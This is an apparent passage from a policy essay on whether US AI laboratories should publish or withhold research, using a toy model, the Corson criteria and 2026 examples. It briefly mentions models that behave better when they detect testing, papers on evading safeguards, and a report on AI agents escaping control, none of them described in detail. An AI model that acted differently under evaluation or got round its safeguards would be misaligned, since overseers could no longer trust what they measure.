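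Because the leading companies had already stopped publishing their best methods, Aschenbrenner was mostly asking them to guard what they had. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion piece, applies the argument to models that companies use internally. A Chinese developer that stole one could use it to speed up its own research, or distil it into a smaller model that needs fewer chips. The article recommends that intelligence agencies warn companies about attempted thefts and publish security guidance. It acknowledges that some experts say commercial security products can't currently protect internet-connected systems from a hostile state.

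The philosopher Nick Bostrom had given a different reason for secrecy in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He expected that sharing AI science and code would mostly benefit society in the short run. Later on, it might bring the leading developers so close together that any of them who slowed down to make a system safe would lose the race. A developer with a year's lead can spend part of it on safety, but one with a week's lead cannot. (Bostrom did not extend this worry to safety methods, which he thought developers should probably share.)

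Anthropic made a decision of the kind Bostrom had in mind. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. A company can accept such a delay more easily if competitors can't use the time to catch up. This argument applies to American competitors as much as to Chinese ones, so it would not justify a rule that let American laboratories read one another's work.

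### Publishing by default

The case for openness starts from how many people in the publishing country would use a paper. The Corson panel made this argument about the transistor, and R Street's *Model Panic* makes it about software. R Street, a free-market think tank, credits America's lead in computing to open programs that anyone could inspect and improve. One example is the Linux operating system, which runs more than 96 per cent of the world's million busiest servers. Linux began with a student in Helsinki, but the argument still holds because American companies profited greatly from it.

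R Street also doubts that restrictions hold. Claude Mythos had found hundreds of security flaws in the Firefox browser, and in April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to it. Within weeks, two security firms reported comparable results on the same codebases, using many older open models in parallel. Anthropic had already shown that there were flaws to find, which made the firms' task easier, but they did not have access to Mythos or its weights.

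American researchers who want to study modern training methods already depend heavily on Chinese papers. A forum comment headed *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* names DeepSeek's V3 and R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 as the most advanced models whose makers have published their methods. If American companies publish even less, more American students will learn from Chinese work, which is freely available for now but could be restricted by Beijing. Start-ups would also lose. The chief executive of Iris.ai, a European start-up, told The Next Web that DeepMind's rules would stifle innovation. Her company presumably benefits from free research, as do many others.

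Bostrom thought another advantage of openness was that it makes it harder for one company or government to monopolise powerful AI. Someone who fears such a monopoly might accept a somewhat faster Chinese programme to avoid it.

### Restricting a narrow class

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest judging each publication by whether it gives more help to people who would misuse it or to people who would defend against that misuse. They deliberately leave out other benefits, such as economic growth. A paper does little for attackers if they would have found the result anyway or can't use it, and little for defenders if there is no good fix or the fix is too expensive to spread.

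Publishing a software flaw usually helps defenders more than attackers, because a programmer can often write a patch within weeks and automatic updates then deliver it to everyone. Flaws in physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys, and the only complete remedy was to replace the locks. Publishing nuclear engineering research helps defenders even less, since knowing how a centrifuge is designed does not help anyone protect against a nuclear weapon.

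Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI often resembles the locks, because it exploits habits that people cannot easily change. In one fraud, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. People recognise one another by voice, and a software update cannot change that. Automatic detection may not help much either. A University of Washington team built a fake-news generator called Grover and a detector for its articles, and found that articles that got past the detector were harder to catch afterwards. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of AI cases.

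Their paper describes a "Goldilocks zone" of readers who are skilled enough to use a result but not to discover it. Who falls into the zone depends on what a company releases. A fraudster needs a finished tool, while DeepSeek's engineers can write their own code and would gain most from an original idea. A rule meant to stop criminals would therefore restrict weights and easy-to-use software, while a rule meant to slow China would restrict the ideas in research papers, though much of the public debate treats these as the same policy.

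Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that somebody else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision they want the whole field to make. This works for a profession with shared rules, but American researchers can't make rules for Chinese companies such as Moonshot. If a Chinese company is likely to publish a method in four months, withholding it in America will probably delay its release by four months at most.

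The record of Soviet and East German collecting offers one argument for a narrow restriction on publishing. A small share of what the VPK and the Stasi collected provided most of the benefit, so withholding a few important results might achieve much of what general secrecy would. But those results are hard to recognise in advance. The NSA could recognise them in cryptography because it used cryptography itself. In AI, the best judges work for AI companies, which have commercial reasons to call a method dangerous.

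### Months gained and months lost

A simple model can show when withholding a paper helps the country that withholds it. Let R be the number of months a rival would need to get the method working without the paper, whether through rediscovery, hiring or theft, and let C be the number it would need with the paper. Withholding the paper delays the rival by R − C months.

Researchers at home also lose time. Those outside the company would need H months without the paper and c months with it. If they do a share s of the country's work in the field, the country loses s × (H − c) months on average. Withholding pays when

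R − C > s × (H − c).

The numbers below are invented. They assume that outsiders do half of the domestic work and need two months to copy a paper.

| Situation | Rival with paper (C) | Rival without it (R) | Home without it (H) | Rival's delay | Loss at home | Effect of withholding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The method is hard to find and the secret holds | 2 | 12 | 12 | 10 | 5 | gains 5 months |
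| Many laboratories are close to finding it | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | gains 1 month |
| The rival steals it | 2 | 3 | 12 | 1 | 5 | loses 4 months |
| The rival lacks the chips to use it quickly | 10 | 12 | 12 | 2 | 5 | loses 3 months |

With the other figures in the first row unchanged, secrecy helps only if the rival takes more than seven months to get the method. If the rival gets it sooner, the delay is shorter than the five months lost at home. When many laboratories are close to the same discovery, secrecy achieves little but also does little harm, because researchers at home soon find the method too. Secrecy does most harm when spies can get the method but the country's own universities can't. Aschenbrenner was therefore right to treat secrecy and security as one problem. A company that withholds a method but guards it badly may leave its country worse off than if it had published.

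In these results, a month of delay to the rival is worth as much as a month of progress at home. Someone who values progress at home twice as highly would see no gain from withholding the method, even in the first row, while someone who thinks the rival's military use of AI is the overriding danger might withhold it in every row.

The model also leaves out what a company loses by not publishing. ByteDance and Tsinghua researchers improved on DeepSeek's published method and reported their changes, which DeepSeek could then read. OpenAI could hardly have received outside corrections to the training method behind o1, because nobody outside the company had seen it.

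Few real values are available for the model's variables, but the history of reasoning models provides some. The ByteDance and Tsinghua team took about two months to match DeepSeek's results using its paper, so C may be about two months for a strong laboratory. DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI began selling o1. If OpenAI had published its method on the day it released o1, DeepSeek might have saved about two months.

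An American competitor may have taken much longer to use the same method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a commentator's running thread, notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. If Anthropic's speed-up came from the same kind of training, as the commentator suspects, it came about a year later. But METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to the company's use of AI in its own research. The model's turning point falls between two months and a year, so the evidence from reasoning models does not settle whether withholding research is worthwhile.

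### Testing the model on evidence from 2026

On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in models' abilities. This made AI papers seem more consequential. 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train, and Kaplan thought a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding that number in a single training run.

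This makes a good method more valuable both to a rival and to the Americans who can't read about it. In the model, that makes the gain or loss larger but doesn't turn one into the other. But Kaplan's figures weaken the fourth row. If good methods reduce the computing power a frontier model needs, a rival with few chips can use a method sooner, which favours withholding.

Kaplan also called computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since developers need it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. A rival short of chips would therefore be slower to rediscover a method. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the pace of software progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45. By this formula, a Chinese laboratory with as much labour as an American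 one but a fifth of the computing power would progress at 0.2^0.45, or about half, of the American pace. A method that took the Americans six months to find would take the Chinese laboratory about a year, or less if it already knew the method existed.

Papers on model design may also contain the smaller part of what a company knows. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using a public recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better designs and training techniques made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain of roughly 44-fold came entirely from openly published work. They caution that data quality may matter less for large models, and that the main value of better designs was to make very large training runs possible.

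Two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October, which is evidence that some secrets would not last long. The hypothesis held that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is a standard logic problem that involves finding values that satisfy a list of conditions. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of a faster method on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation ten days later, and Anthropic describes the two discoveries as independent. If either company had kept quiet, it would have had the result to itself for a few weeks at most.

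A training method might stay secret longer. The hypothesis was a famous target that any company with a powerful new model might have tried, whereas outsiders may not even know that a trick for keeping a large training run stable exists. The two companies also had models of similar strength, and a Chinese laboratory with a weaker model might have needed several more months. As AI models do more of the research, how long a secret lasts may come to depend on how far ahead a company's models are. American companies' lead has recently been about seven months.

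Publication also led to a simpler refutation within a month of the announcements. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes it for other mathematicians. Neither company would have received that help if it had kept its proof secret.

Disclosure can also protect defenders. Suppose an American company's model found a way to forge digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, under a proposed standard that nobody had yet adopted. By Shevlane and Dafoe's test, the company should publish, because an attacker would have no users to harm and the designers could repair or withdraw the standard.

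Keeping quiet about the flaw would be riskier than publishing it. The security firms that reported results comparable to those of Mythos used open models, and a foreign intelligence service could do the same. If it found the flaw and told nobody, the United States might adopt the standard and rely on it for years. The decision to publish is harder when an attack affects systems already in use, because publication starts a race between attackers and the people installing the fix.

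### Four items under the Corson criteria

The four tests that the Corson panel proposed for university research in 1982 can also be used to sort the output of an AI laboratory. The table applies them to a new reinforcement learning method for training models, the weights of an unreleased American frontier model, a method for identifying models that behave better when they detect that they are being tested, and an unpatched flaw in widely used software.

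| Item | Does the field move quickly from research to use? | Is there a clear military use, or a production method? | Would China gain a near-term military advantage? | Is the United States the only source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training method | Yes | Yes, a production method | Uncertain | Seldom for long |
| Frontier weights | Yes | Yes, for example in hacking | Probably, with enough chips | Yes, for some months |
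| Safety result | Yes | Usually not | Unlikely | Often not |
| Software flaw | Yes | Yes | Yes, until users install a fix | Nobody can be sure |

Only the frontier weights clearly qualify. OpenAI and Anthropic already keep their strongest weights secret, but their security against theft is inadequate, and no publication rule would fix that. The answer also changes over time. The Llama model behind ChatBIT would fail the last test today, because Chinese companies now publish better models.

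Most training methods fail the third or fourth test. There is no public evidence that the Chinese military has gained an advantage from an American training paper, and DeepSeek found some of o1's core ideas on its own. But the last test should be applied carefully, because a rival capable of finding a result may still miss it, as the Germans did with carbon. A company might reasonably withhold a method for a while if several strong laboratories had tried the same approach and abandoned it.

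Safety results are the easiest to clear for publication, though some have other uses. In 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind researchers published a way to train AI on human preferences, partly as safety research. OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT helpful enough for a mass market. A paper on how models evade their safeguards can also teach people to evade them. These other uses are a reason to check individual papers, and perhaps to remove a working attack, but they do not justify holding back safety research in general.

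The criteria work badly for the software flaw. It meets most of them, which would suggest restricting it, but the people who maintain the software need to know about it at once. The Corson panel considered what an adversary might learn from publication, but not whether publication would help anyone defend themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe's framework adds that question. Security researchers usually deal with it by telling the maker first and the public later. Google's team normally gives a company 90 days before publishing, a month longer than the reviews the panel would have allowed.

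### What outsiders can no longer check

Companies that keep their methods secret also make it harder for others to judge whether their models are safe. In 2024 Google promised to report publicly on its models' abilities and risks. Fortune (2025) reported that Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, the document that describes how a developer built and tested a model, and published a six-page card three weeks later. Google could have described its tests of the model without revealing how it trained it.

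Evidence about the risks of AI is sometimes also a commercial secret. In autumn 2026 METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR unusual access but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, but readers have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

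Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's risk report. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, objecting among other things to the size and wording of a staff survey. Redaction is also not always a serious obstacle. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might escape control. All four companies took part, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

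Lawmakers have relied on numbers they could not check. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use a threshold of 10^26 training calculations to decide which models are subject to their main safety duties, according to 机器之心. Until December 2026 the public did not know that most of that year's Claude models fell below this threshold, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had been asking since June for a threshold of 10^25. Legislators could have assessed that request more easily if they had known how much computation the models used in training.

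Safety researchers outside the companies lose more than policymakers do. Kaplan disclosed that among four recent Claude models, those built on stronger base models behaved better in an automated test of alignment. He also warned that badly designed reinforcement learning can magnify bad behaviour, and said that Anthropic runs thousands of training environments in which a design error might do this. If he is right, researchers need to study those environments, but hardly anyone outside the company can. Kaplan acknowledged that the test results are preliminary, because the best-behaved model was also the most likely to notice it was being tested.

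The published refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis got more thorough scrutiny. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, needed only OpenAI's paper to calculate a figure it had left out, the size a problem must reach before the new algorithm does better than trying every possibility. That size is at least 2^131071 variables or clauses, far more than any computer could store. The theorem overturned an important assumption in computer science, but the algorithm has no practical use.

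Companies can disclose some useful information without giving away their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published curves showing how well successive models predict text, including some unreleased models. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has also begun to report how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) asks companies for data on how the benefit of a new method changes with the size of a training run. Outsiders can't easily measure this themselves. Patel and Han's largest runs used 10^19 calculations, ten million times fewer than a 10^26 run, and a method that barely helps at that size may help a great deal at the frontier. Competitors would learn from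 the data how well a company's methods work at each size, but not how to reproduce them.
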